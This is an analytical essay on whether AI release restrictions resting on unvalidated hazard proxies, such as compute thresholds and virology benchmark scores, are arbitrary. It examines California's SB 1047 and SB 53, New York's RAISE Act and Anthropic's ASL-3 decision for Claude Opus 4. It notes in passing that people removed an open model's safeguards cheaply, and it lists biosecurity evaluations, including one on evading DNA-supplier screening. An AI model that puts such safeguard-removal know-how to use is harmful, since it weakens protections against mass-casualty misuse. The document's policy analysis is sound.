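# The argument that unvalidated hazard proxies make AI release restrictions arbitrary

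## What the argument claims

AI companies and some lawmakers hold back AI models, or attach conditions to their release, because of measurements that stand in for dangers nobody can observe directly. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) states that in 2025 OpenAI's model o3 outperformed 94% of experts on a test of troubleshooting laboratory work with viruses. Later that year, OpenAI released two newer models, ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5-Thinking, with extra safeguards as a precaution. *AI Outperforms Virologists, Raising Bioweapon Concerns* (2025), an entry in the OECD's register of AI incidents and hazards, notes that no direct harm had yet occurred.

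Critics object to decisions of this kind, and to laws that work the same way. Their case is spread over letters to legislators, academic papers and essays, and it comes down to five steps:

1. Developers and lawmakers restrict the release of a model when a hazard proxy crosses a line.
2. Nobody has shown that the proxy predicts harm.
3. A restriction with such a trigger is arbitrary.
4. Its costs fall on open-weight developers, smaller firms and users, while incumbent companies gain.
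5. The restriction is therefore unjustified.

Steps 1, 2 and 4 are factual claims that evidence could in principle settle. Step 3 is a judgement about what support a rule needs. Step 4 is also independent of steps 2 and 3, because the strength of the evidence for a restriction doesn't determine how much it costs small firms.

### Proxies and thresholds

A hazard proxy is something measurable that stands in for a danger no one can observe directly. Medicine uses proxies routinely. A doctor cannot observe a patient's future stroke, so she measures blood pressure and prescribes a drug when the reading passes a threshold. In AI, the usual proxies are scores on tests of dangerous knowledge and the amount of computing power used to train a model.

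A compute threshold applies rules to a model based on the computing power used to train it. The European Union's AI Act, for example, puts heavier duties on the provider of a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), whatever the model can do. A capability threshold is based on a model's abilities. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company wrote for itself, ties particular safety measures to particular things a model can do. Compute can be measured beforehand, but the amount needed for a given ability keeps falling as algorithms improve, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). A developer can also raise a model's ability after training by letting it use more compute on each answer.

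Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, call training compute a "very imperfect proxy" for risk and capability a better one. They would still use compute as a first filter, because developers can measure it and forecast it early. Ideally, they would use risk thresholds, which limit the likelihood and severity of the harm itself. In American aviation, for example, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. AI companies set no such limits, and Koessler and her co-authors think estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable for companies to rely on such thresholds. They also grant that it is unclear whether the capability thresholds companies do use keep risk at an acceptable level. Critics and people who favour thresholds therefore agree on part of step 2.

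Restrictions on a model that crosses the threshold vary widely. A developer can keep the model on its own servers, where it can monitor use, give selected defenders an early copy so that they can prepare, or publish the model with safeguards built in. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) compares these options with a nearly unrestricted release. Laws can require as little as a registration form. The word "restriction" in the argument covers all of these measures, although requiring a form calls for different evidence than forbidding a release.

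### Open weights, and who pays

The weights of a model are the numbers it acquires in training, and they determine how it turns a question into an answer. An open-weight model is one whose weights anybody can download, study, alter and run. DeepSeek's R1 and Meta's Llama 4 are examples, while most people reach Claude or GPT-5 only through their makers' servers. Publication is irreversible. A hosting site can take a file down, but copies survive elsewhere, and a motivated user can strip out the safeguards by further training. (Downloadable does not always mean usable. Moonshot, the Chinese developer of Kimi K3, published that model's weights in July 2026 and recommends at least 64 accelerator chips to run it.)

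Step 4 starts from these facts. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can respond to a worrying test score by adding filters and monitoring, and continue selling access. A developer that publishes weights has no servers on which to monitor use, so the same score may prevent it from releasing the model at all. Smaller firms that build on open weights would then go without the model too.

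Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm that has invested in nearly a hundred AI companies, objected to the compliance costs of SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest models. The firm wrote that large software companies have "armies of lawyers" for such duties, while startups would have to hire expensive outside counsel. Commey describes a motive for incumbents to favor controlled access, which protects a laboratory's subscription revenue and its hold on users whether or not it improves security. He also describes the opposite failure, in which a company may publish a model to undercut a competitor or set a technical standard while other people bear the harm from misuse.

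### Validity and uplift

A measurement can mislead in two ways. It can lack construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what people say it measures. For example, a blood pressure cuff that is too small for the patient's arm gives a reading that is too high, so the doctor bases treatment on the wrong blood pressure. A measurement can also lack predictive validity, the degree to which it forecasts the outcome people use it to forecast. Even a perfect cuff would lack predictive validity for strokes if blood pressure had nothing to do with them.

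A virology test has construct validity if a high score reflects an ability to rescue a failing experiment rather than only skill at answering written questions. It has predictive validity if attacks become more likely after the release of high-scoring models than after the release of low-scoring ones.

Developers sometimes acknowledge the limits of their tests in print. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) ranks its model among the highest performers on a virology test, but says that the test covers knowledge relevant to risk and does not measure the ability to carry out misuse from end to end. The Beam team also left out 172 of the 279 questions because they require images, although laboratory work involves a fair amount of visual observation.

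The problem extends beyond biology. According to Bengio and colleagues, many benchmarks fail to measure the ability they are meant to assess, for instance because a multiple-choice format lets a model find the right answer by a shortcut. Good scores also do not reliably predict behaviour in use. In a study of more than 300,000 real interactions in a medical setting, models with strong scores still gave unsafe or ambiguous answers. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) holds that most AI risk evaluations tend to underestimate the worst cases. Step 2, as the critics state it, therefore leaves open whether an unvalidated proxy overstates or understates the danger.

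Uplift is a more demanding measure than a test score. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) defines harmful capability uplift as the marginal advantage a determined user gains from a model relative to documents, search engines and software already available. If 20 out of 100 novices complete a laboratory task with the internet alone, and 30 out of 100 complete it with the internet and a model, the uplift is ten percentage points, or a factor of 1.5. A model could score very well on a written test and provide no uplift, because a search engine would have helped as much or because the hard part of the task is manual skill. Marginal risk applies the same comparison to a whole release, measuring how much danger it adds to what existing models and tools already make possible. Uplift experiments are scarce, and the same paper finds that the existing ones, including several by developers, suffer from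 small samples, missing control groups and methods too different to compare.

### Why predictive validation is hard

Doctors trust blood pressure as a predictor of stroke because researchers followed large numbers of people for years and counted the strokes. Nobody can do the same for AI-assisted biological attacks, because there have been almost no attacks to count. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) cites attacks by the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and the American anthrax letters as attacks by terrorists or lone actors that shaped the rules on biological safety. Both came long before today's language models.

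A clean record is weak evidence of safety. Suppose developers had released 50 models that scored above some line, and no attack had followed. If each release independently had a 6% chance of contributing to an attack, the chance of seeing no attacks would still be about 4.5% (0.94^50). By the usual 5% standard, 50 releases without an attack therefore barely rule out a 6% risk per release, which would be enormous. If the models below the line have a clean record too, there is no difference in outcomes for the score to predict.

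The restrictions also make it harder to tell whether the scores predict harm. If a developer puts safeguards on every model that scores above the threshold and no harm follows, the score may have been a false alarm or the safeguards may have worked. Distinguishing the two would require releasing some high-scoring models without safeguards, which few people would accept.

Researchers also can't easily test the dangerous task itself. A study that measured how much a model helps people make a weapon could break national security laws or the Biological Weapons Convention, and publishing the results could itself do harm. Researchers therefore often use what Bengio and colleagues call "benign proxy tasks", such as culturing low-risk bacteria. This is a reasonable workaround, but it checks one proxy against another. The task is also only part of what Peppin and colleagues describe as the biorisk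 chain, in which someone must form a malicious intention, develop an idea, turn it into biological data such as a genome, turn the data into something alive, culture and test it, and disperse it successfully. A written test covers a few of these steps at most.

### Four meanings of "arbitrary"

Step 3 is the inference from a gap in the evidence to a fault in the rule. It depends on the word "arbitrary", which people use in at least four ways.

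In the plainest sense of "arbitrary", a decision is arbitrary if there is no reason for it, like a ban on releasing models on Tuesdays. Step 3 would then mean that the proxy has no connection with the danger. Step 2 does not establish this, because it is only the claim that nobody has demonstrated a link, which does not show that there is none. A critic who uses the word this way has to argue that a model's knowledge of laboratory work, or the compute used to train it, is irrelevant to what a malicious user could do with it.

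People also call a line arbitrary when it could just as well be drawn somewhere else. American cardiologists moved the line for high blood pressure from 140 to 130 in 2017, and nobody concluded that blood pressure was meaningless. Andreessen Horowitz's objection to the "arbitrary and shifting threshold" of SB 1047 was partly about where the line was drawn. The R Street Institute's *Coalition letter on California bill SB 1047* objected partly on the same grounds, pointing out that computing costs fall quickly, so a competitor could train a similar model six months later for less money and escape the bill. In this sense of "arbitrary", step 3 does not depend on step 2, because any cut-off on a continuous scale is open to the complaint, even when the proxy has been validated over decades.

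Critics mainly use "arbitrary" in a third sense, to mean that a restriction rests on too little evidence. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that a government that limits people's freedom owes them a justification they could not reasonably reject, so the burden of proof lies on whoever wants the restriction. They give limits on open releases as an example of a policy that burdens some people more than others. They are criticizing forecasts of human extinction, so applying their principle to test scores requires a further step.

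On this reading, step 3 follows from step 2 only with an added premise about how much evidence is enough. That amount may depend on what the rule requires. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) calls for careful cost-benefit analysis before a government prevents the deployment of certain models, but for much less before it requires developers to register them. A ban could therefore be arbitrary even if the same evidence is enough to justify a registration requirement.

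Lawyers use "arbitrary" more narrowly. In many legal systems, a court can strike down an official decision because the authority gave no adequate reasons for it. Step 3 then becomes a claim about the reasoning on the record, and the strength of a regulator's evidence might matter less than how well it explained its decision. This meaning applies only to public bodies, so OpenAI's choice to put safeguards on its own product is not arbitrary in this sense, regardless of how good the test behind it is.

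The argument works only if "arbitrary" keeps the same meaning from step 3 to step 5. Showing that a restriction lacks adequate evidence is much harder than showing that its threshold could have been set a little higher or lower, which is easy. The conclusion that the restriction is unjustified needs something closer to a lack of adequate evidence.

### Who argues what

Open-source advocates want to protect the free circulation of models and code. In the *Open Letter* that asked California's governor to veto SB 1047, they called for regulation "grounded in evidence" and said the bill fell short of that. Academic sceptics such as Narayanan and Kapoor object to turning hunches into numbers and numbers into policy. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026), a newer academic criticism, focuses on measurement itself and argues that a regulator "cannot govern a quantity it mismeasures".

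Investors and trade groups talk mostly about cost and competition. Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* lists TechNet and the Software and Information Industry Association among the bill's opponents. Some scholars of biological risk, including Peppin and colleagues, argue that information is only an early step toward an attack, and that the need for equipment, materials and hands-on laboratory skill stops most people long before they could carry one out.

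On the other side, governance researchers defend thresholds as filters. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) accept that other measures track risk better, but they value compute because regulators can check it before a model exists and developers find it hard to evade. Some developers also want rules of this type. Anthropic, for example, argues for regulation that demands more as capability rises. Forecasters such as Molly Hickman of the forecasting site Metaculus reject the idea that rare events cannot be usefully estimated. Hickman makes this case in *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor.

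Others defend acting early. A committee analysis for the California Assembly presents both the critics' complaint about limited evidence and a warning from the *International AI Safety Report* that waiting for stronger evidence could leave society unprepared. Some biologists accept the critics' point about laboratory work but still want thresholds. In *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) find that practical skill remains a substantial barrier for novices, but recommend capability thresholds with duties in proportion to the danger.

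## Objections to SB 1047 and its computing threshold

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29. Scott Wiener, the Democratic state senator who wrote the bill, had amended it several times to meet objections. The debate is hard to follow because critics often attacked provisions that were later removed.

### What the bill required

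The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered a model if its training both used more than 10²⁶ operations and required computing power costing more than $100 million at average cloud prices. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model (adjusted its trained weights with additional data) using at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost above $10 million, became the developer of a new covered model. From 2027, a state agency would reset the operation thresholds every year, but the dollar thresholds could change only through inflation adjustments or new legislation.

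The bill dealt with "critical harm", which meant mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. The definition also included harm on that scale from a model acting with little human oversight, if the same conduct by a person would be a crime involving intent, recklessness or gross negligence. Other harms of comparable severity counted too. The definition excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, so it contained a rough test of marginal risk.

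Before training, a developer had to protect the model against theft, be able to shut it down, and publish a safety protocol that included a testing procedure. Before release, it had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, record its tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and take reasonable care to install safeguards. After that, it had to undergo yearly outside audits, send the attorney general a signed statement each year, and report any safety incident within 72 hours.

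SB 1047 also barred developers from making a covered model available if there was "an unreasonable risk" that the model, or a derivative of it, would cause or materially enable a critical harm.

The bill used compute to determine which developers it covered, but what they could release depended on a judgement of risk. A developer could publish a model trained with ten times the threshold of 10²⁶ operations if the risk was reasonable, and the bill set no test score at which a risk became unreasonable. It relied on two hazard proxies. Compute triggered precautions and paperwork, and whatever tests the developer chose informed the release decision. Most critics objected to the use of compute.

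SB 1047's civil penalties could reach 10% of the cost of the training compute for a first violation that caused injury, property damage or an imminent threat to public safety, and 30% for later violations. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) describes the final amendments as letting the attorney general sue only when critical harm was imminent or had already occurred. The final text looks broader, because it requires harm or an imminent threat for civil penalties but not for injunctions, which it lists separately. Read literally, it would have let the attorney general ask a court to stop a release because of the risk alone.

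### Objections to provisions that changed or never existed

While an early draft was before the legislature, the R Street Institute published a coalition letter objecting that developers would have to "guarantee" that nobody could misuse their models. The objection was aimed at a "limited duty exemption", which let a developer escape most duties by certifying that its model had no hazardous capability. The developer had to decide this before training, when there was no model to test. The California Chamber of Commerce called this a catch-22, and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) removed the exemption in June. The complaint about timing was right about the early draft, but the word "guarantee" was wrong even then, because the draft asked for "reasonable assurance" and stated that this did not mean full certainty, as Brookings points out. The final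 bill asked for "reasonable care", a familiar standard in negligence law.

Y Combinator, which funds startups, promoted the claim that developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse. Early drafts of the bill required developers to submit safety documents under penalty of perjury, a provision the legislature later removed. Perjury in California requires knowingly making a false statement, so an honest mistake about a model's abilities would not have been perjury under any draft.

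Claims that the bill covered small companies were also mostly false. Andreessen Horowitz argued that it applied to fine-tuning regardless of cost. This was partly true of the June draft, which had no dollar minimum for fine-tuning but did have a minimum of 3 × 10²⁵ operations. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler estimated that 10²⁶ operations would cost about $70 million, assuming a low rental price for chips. At that rate, the fine-tuning minimum would have cost about $21 million, so a startup wouldn't reach it by accident. The final bill added an explicit $10 million condition.

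Mozilla's *Statement on SB 1047* (2024) objected that the bill did not require anyone to update the thresholds as AI proved safe. The final text did require yearly updates, which had to reflect the scientific literature and single out models that posed a significant risk. A narrower version of the objection still applied, because the factors listed for these updates included the compute used to train models already identified as dangerous but not evidence that large models were harmless. An agency could still have raised the threshold on such evidence.

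### Size as a proxy for danger

Newsom (2024) objected in his veto message that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that smaller, specialized models might prove equally or more dangerous, and that the law could give the public "a false sense of security". He added that the bill did not take into account whether a system was used in a high-risk setting or handled sensitive data. He described the bill correctly on both points. The Assembly committee had conceded in June that a model trained with 10²⁵ operations might one day cause a critical harm, and that models trained with 10²⁶ might be completely harmless.

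If small models can be dangerous, however, the remedy is to cover more models or find a better measure. Newsom's point gives no reason to think models above the threshold are safe. His objection is therefore weak support for critics who think AI restrictions already go too far.

In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), the computer scientist Sara Hooker found no justification in any existing policy for choosing 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ rather than a smaller or larger number. The known effects of scale, such as more toxic text and more leakage of memorized private data, appear in models far below either threshold. She also showed that size is a poor guide to performance. Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters easily outperformed Falcon, an older model with 180 billion, and Aya 23 beat BLOOM with 4.5% as many parameters. Better data and training methods made up for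 the difference. Hooker recommended a threshold that moves with each year's models, combined with an index of several measures of risk.

Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds but accept much of this objection. They argue that compute correlates with a model's error in training, that error correlates with ability, and ability correlates with risk. Because none of these correlations is perfect, they call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk and defend it only as an early filter for choosing which models to examine more closely. The EU similarly applies extra duties to online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users, although a large platform isn't necessarily harmful. In their view, exceeding a crude threshold should trigger light duties, and tests of the model itself should determine the more demanding ones.

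Examples like Llama and Falcon show that size does not reliably indicate which of two models is more capable. But a compute threshold only needs to catch the models that first acquire a dangerous ability. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* makes this case, noting that the leading language models have consistently been the ones trained with the most compute. This is compatible with all of Hooker's findings about older and smaller models. Compute indicates fairly well which models will first acquire an ability, but much less well which models will have it two years later.

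Later models are a serious problem for a compute threshold. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a developer can train a cheap model on the outputs of an expensive one (distillation), or fine-tune an existing model, typically with less than 1% of the original compute. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) adds that extra computation on each answer could make a model below the threshold as capable as those above it, though an older model given 100,000 times the computation may be unable to use most of it. A threshold that counted computation during use would be much harder for a regulator to apply, because it would depend on what each user did with the model. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) treats such gaps as loopholes to close and still uses compute to select models for further tests.

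The $100 million condition made the gap wider. At Heim and Koessler's price, $100 million would have bought about 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations in 2024, so the cost condition was already harder to meet than the computing threshold. They also report that the amount of computation a dollar buys doubles roughly every two years. On that trend, $100 million would buy almost 6 × 10²⁶ operations after four years, and a model trained with 5 × 10²⁶ would fall outside the law. The International Center for Law & Economics' *CA SB 1047 AI bill coalition letter* (2024) called it "nonsensical" that a later competitor could escape the bill, and this was still possible under the final text. The condition protected small firms, but as computation became cheaper, the law's coverage would correspond less to the ability it was meant to address.

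The policy analyst Dean Ball also argues, in Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, that a threshold gives developers another reason to use less compute, to avoid scrutiny. This is true, but the effect is probably small. A company facing a $100 million computing bill already wants to reduce it, and Heim and Koessler note that for a given training method, a developer that cuts compute gets a less capable model.

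### Known facts and missing standards

Ball's main objection was that the evidence of danger did not yet justify the bill, which had little to do with compute. In his newsletter Hyperdimensional, he wrote that if models became so dangerous that releasing them without extensive testing would be wildly irresponsible, the amended bill would be among the lightest ways to reduce the harm. But he did not think models were that dangerous yet, and he wrote that "public policy should react to known facts". He thought the bill's supporters bore a high burden of proof because it would alter the conditions under which open-source software had flourished, and he judged that they had not met it.

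Newsom's veto message differs from Ball's position, although it is sometimes taken as agreement with him. Newsom wrote that California must not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he rejected a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He did not define the phrase, but it presumably means measuring how models' abilities have changed and projecting them forward. On that reading, Newsom wanted better forecasting, while Ball wanted the danger to be visible before the state acted.

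In his office's statement, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Senator Scott Wiener called any implication that the bill lacked an empirical basis "patently absurd", citing the leading researchers who helped write it and a survey in which 73% of AI researchers expressed substantial or extreme concern about AI falling into the hands of dangerous groups. This is evidence that experts were worried, but it doesn't show that danger begins near 10²⁶ operations, and no one involved claimed to have shown that. The Assembly committee thought it possible but unlikely that GPT-4 could cause a critical harm, and estimated that the most advanced models of the day had used about a tenth of the bill's compute threshold. The bill was deliberately aimed at models that did not yet exist. Anthropic offered a forecast to justify this. According to Kohler (2024), in *All Eyes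 on Sacramento*, the company saw a trend toward serious misuse in perhaps one to three years.

The critics had a stronger case about the tests. Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, complained that the bill created "a mandate to meet standards that don't exist", according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. House Science Committee Democrats wrote to the speaker of the California Assembly that the necessary standards, benchmarks and evaluations were "significantly underdeveloped", and that such a restrictive law lacked an evidentiary basis. Ball made the same complaint about standards.

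Supporters saw the missing detail as a strength because developers would write their own protocols, consult guidance from the federal standards agency, and revise their methods as the science improved. A law that required the tests available in 2024 would have become outdated. In an essay for Fortune (2024), Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, called the bill "technically sound" and praised its focus on protocols over fixed procedures.

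The bill's flexible standard did not settle which risks were unreasonable. Suppose a developer's model did well on a virology test and the company released it with safeguards. If someone later used the model in an attack, a court would have to decide whether the risk had been unreasonable at the time of release. The bill listed the quality of the developer's protocol, and how it compared with other developers' protocols, as relevant but not conclusive. Nobody could have told the company beforehand what score was too high, because nobody knew how scores related to attacks. This objection applies the argument about unvalidated proxies to the clause that could have stopped a release, and no amendment resolved it.

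### Whether safety belongs to the model

In *AI safety is not a model property*, published in AI as Normal Technology, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that one cannot tell whether a model is safe from the model alone. In their example, a phishing email may tell the reader that a project deadline is near and ask them to open an attachment. The words are ordinary, and the harm lies in the attachment, which the model is never given. To refuse to write such emails, a model would have to refuse to write ordinary ones too. They make a similar point about biology, where most of an attacker's questions would be about general laboratory work. They also say that policymakers chose the 10²⁶ threshold "rather arbitrarily" because they had no meaningful basis for choosing a number.

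In *Blenders Versus Bombs, or Why California's Proposed AI Law is Bad for Everyone*, Andrew Ng, the founder of DeepLearning.AI, compared AI models to electric motors, which can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. If the law made motor manufacturers liable for bombs, he argued, they would stop making useful motors, so regulators should look at the blender or the bomb instead. He specifically criticized the draft bill's definition of "hazardous capability", which the June amendments replaced. His broader objection still applied to the final bill, which placed its duties on the maker of the general-purpose model.

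*AI safety is sometimes a model property* argues that some precautions make sense at the level of the model and others where people use it. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves allow exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful whatever anyone does with them. Their phishing example concerns a model answering a single request without being able to see what the user intends, whereas the bill concerned a developer's decision to release a model. A developer making that decision can consider the whole range of likely users, the safeguards, and what the model adds to existing tools. The bill required that broader assessment, but only for mass casualties and comparable damage. Ng's comparison also doesn't match the bill, which in its final form held developers responsible for failing to take reasonable care, not for every harmful use.

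The same model might pose an unreasonable risk as a free download but an acceptable one on a monitored server, so a test score alone could not have determined whether its risk was unreasonable under SB 1047.

### The shutdown rule and open weights

The best-known objection came from the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li. In *'The Godmother of AI' says California's well-intended AI bill will harm...* (2024), she warned that a mandatory "kill switch" would devastate open-source development because programmers would hesitate to build on models that someone might switch off. She also called the threshold arbitrary. She acknowledged that academic models fell below it, but said they would come under the law if governments funded universities properly.

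In *Dear Fei-Fei*, the psychologist and AI critic Marcus replied that the shutdown rule did not apply to open models once they left the developer's control. The bill was ambiguous when Li wrote in August. The June amendments limited the duty to derivatives "controlled by a developer", and derivatives included exact copies, but a neighbouring line still referred to "a covered model" without that limit. Li's reading was therefore possible in August, but it was wrong for the bill that reached Newsom, which added the limit to that line too. Her wider claim that "budding coders" would have to predict every use of their models was false for those who did not have $10 million to spend on fine-tuning or $100 million on training.

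A narrower worry about open weights remained valid. The developer had to take reasonable care that derivatives would not cause critical harm, but anyone can make a derivative once the weights are public. Brookings cites a demonstration in which people removed the safeguards from a leading open model in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. By a leaked estimate, GPT-4's training used 13 trillion tokens (word fragments), while OpenAI reported that fine-tuning on roughly 200,000 could begin to change a model's behaviour. Yet the original developer would be responsible for modifications using up to almost a third of the compute threshold for covered models. The Assembly committee wrote that it was "not clear that this is possible".

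The bill's final wording added to the confusion. The definition of a derivative lists copies fine-tuned with up to 3 × 10²⁵ operations "the cost of which" exceeds $10 million. Read literally, this excludes cheap fine-tunes, including one that strips the safeguards for $2.50. A court might well have read it differently, and a company deciding whether to publish its weights could not have relied on either reading.

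Open-source organizations were not uniformly hostile to SB 1047. Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face (2024) told Wiener that they supported responsible development but wanted changes to protect open models. Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face, which hosts open models, told Fortune (2024) that the aim of making developers accountable was consistent with his organization's earlier positions, though he thought the bill misunderstood how people build such models. Mark Lemley, in Stanford Law School's *Is a "Rogue AI" Catastrophe Coming?*, judged that the amendments had reduced the harm to open source but that compliance would remain a significant burden.

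### From SB 1047 to SB 53 and the RAISE Act

After the veto, Newsom convened a working group on frontier models, with Li as one of its three leaders. Its *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published in June 2025, recommended transparency, independent evaluation, whistleblower protections and an incident reporting system. It treated compute as a useful threshold that policymakers should generally combine with other measures. Senator Scott Wiener's office presented the report alongside his new bill and cited developers' own accounts of "concerning capability jumps across threat categories". Some of the evidence Newsom had asked for in 2024 now existed, but it came largely from the tests whose validity was in dispute.

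Wiener's new bill, SB 53, became law on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after the veto. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, lists the law's main duties. Large developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, assess those risks, publish transparency reports and report critical safety incidents to the state. In June 2025 New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, which resembled SB 1047 and included a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it close to SB 53.

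| Law | Trigger for the main duties | Main duties | Ban on risky releases | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | More than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in training compute | Safety protocol, tests, shutdown, audits | Yes | Vetoed in 2024 |
| SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations, and a developer with annual revenue above $500 million | Published framework, risk assessments, transparency and incident reports | No | In force since January 1, 2026 |
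| RAISE Act, as passed | More than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in training compute, with a lower cost limit for distilled models | Safety protocol, incident reports within 72 hours | Yes | Superseded by amendments |
| RAISE Act, as amended | More than 10²⁶ operations, and a developer with annual revenue above $500 million | Published framework, transparency reports, incident reports within 72 hours | No | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |

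Developers below SB 53's revenue limit still have lighter duties, such as publishing a transparency report when they release a new model above the law's computing threshold. Large developers face penalties of up to $1 million per violation. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal a state statute.

### Whether disclosure answers the objection

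Newsom vetoed SB 1047, then signed SB 53, which used the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The duties imposed on developers had changed much more than the proxy. This suggests that he objected less to the compute threshold than to what the state would use it for.

The change matters a great deal for the complaint about weak evidence. If a harmless model crosses the threshold under SB 53, its developer writes unnecessary documents, but the public can still use the model. Under SB 1047, the developer would have faced audits and the risk that a court would later judge the release unlawful. SB 53 is close to what Heim and Koessler recommend, because its crude measure triggers relatively light duties. Even Ball, in Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, considered such thresholds "fine" as a temporary way to get the largest laboratories to talk to the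 government, though probably ineffective for rules that impose costs.

The revenue limit also addresses much of the concern about small firms. It will matter more over time, because more models exceed a fixed computing threshold each year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts between 103 and 306 models above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028, and a median of 81 above 10²⁶. A startup below the revenue limit that trained one of those 81 models would avoid the heaviest duties.

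Disclosure requirements do not address dangerous models below the computing threshold. A small model distilled from a large one can still fall outside SB 53. The law's revenue limit leaves another gap, since a wealthy investor could fund a very capable model at a company with almost no sales. Reports might eventually help show whether compute or test scores predict harm, but they will come mostly from models above 10²⁶ operations. Researchers would also need incident reports from smaller models to determine whether those above the threshold are more dangerous.

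SB 53 can also restrict releases in a less obvious way, by allowing penalties when a large developer fails to follow its own published framework. A company that promises to withhold any model above some capability threshold, and then releases one without changing the promise, may be breaking the law. The company can revise the framework if it publishes its reasons, but until it does, the law can hold it to a test that it chose and that nobody has validated against real attacks.

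## How developers turn biology tests into release decisions

SB 53 lets developers choose their own tests and decide which results are worrying. One of the best documented examples of such choices is Anthropic's decision on Claude Opus 4, which in May 2025 became the first model the company released under a stricter set of safeguards called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Biology was the main reason for the stricter safeguards. In the system card, the report a developer publishes with a model, Anthropic listed its tests, most of the thresholds it had set for them, and its reasons for the decision.

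### The decision on Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's threshold, which had no numerical cutoff, was whether the model could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon and use it. Anthropic compared that help with what people could do using the tools available in 2023.

According to Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections*, a model needs the stricter safeguards if it reaches the threshold or if the company has not yet established that it is far enough below it. Most of the tests were therefore "rule-out" tests, where a low score would show that the model lacked the ability. Tests that could "rule in" the ability are harder to run because they usually require trials with people.

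These were the main tests for the threshold, as Anthropic reported them:

| Test | Line set by Anthropic | Claude Opus 4's result |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Average score of experts, 22.1% | Above the line |
| Two long virology tasks, done with software tools | Below 50% rules the ability out, above 80% rules it in | 83% and 72%, allowing five attempts |
| 33 questions about biological weapons | Matches or beats experts on more than 80% | Beat experts on 17 (52%) |
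| Four sets of general laboratory questions | Human level on all four | Human level on three |
| Getting past the screening that DNA suppliers do | Completes the whole task for at least one pathogen | Completed only parts of it |
| Planning trial with novices | Up to 2.8 times the internet-only score is acceptable, 5 times is a significant added risk | 2.53 times |

The results were mixed. Opus 4 did slightly worse than the earlier Claude Sonnet 3.7 on the weapons questions, though Anthropic considered the human grading unreliable. It exceeded the threshold on the Virology Capabilities Test, but so had Sonnet 3.7, which Anthropic had released with ordinary safeguards. On one of the two virology tasks, it scored above the level meant to show that a model has the ability being tested. Its uplift in the planning trial was within the range Anthropic had called acceptable.

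Anthropic said the virology scores increased its concern, and it called the planning trial's result "sufficiently close" that it could not rule the danger out. It did not take either result literally, which would have meant concluding from the virology task that the model had crossed the threshold and from the planning trial that the risk was acceptable.

Anthropic also used a test with no score. Staff with biosecurity experience at the consulting firm Deloitte spent three days trying to get dangerous help from the model (red-teaming). They reported on whether releasing it without the stricter safeguards would meaningfully increase the risk. They found that the model substantially increased the risk at some steps toward a weapon, but it also made critical errors that would have stopped many people from succeeding.

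An internal team put the results into a report, and a second team criticized it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decided to apply the safeguards as a provisional precaution because they couldn't rule out that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, though they hadn't found that it had.

Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic assessed at the same time, kept the ordinary safeguards. It scored 55% and 64% on the virology tasks, in the middle range where Anthropic's scheme called for further evaluation. But its planning uplift was only 1.70, and Deloitte's experts thought it performed much like Sonnet 3.7. Anthropic therefore had some basis in measurement for treating the two models differently, although no single threshold separated them.

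### What Anthropic measured and what it judged

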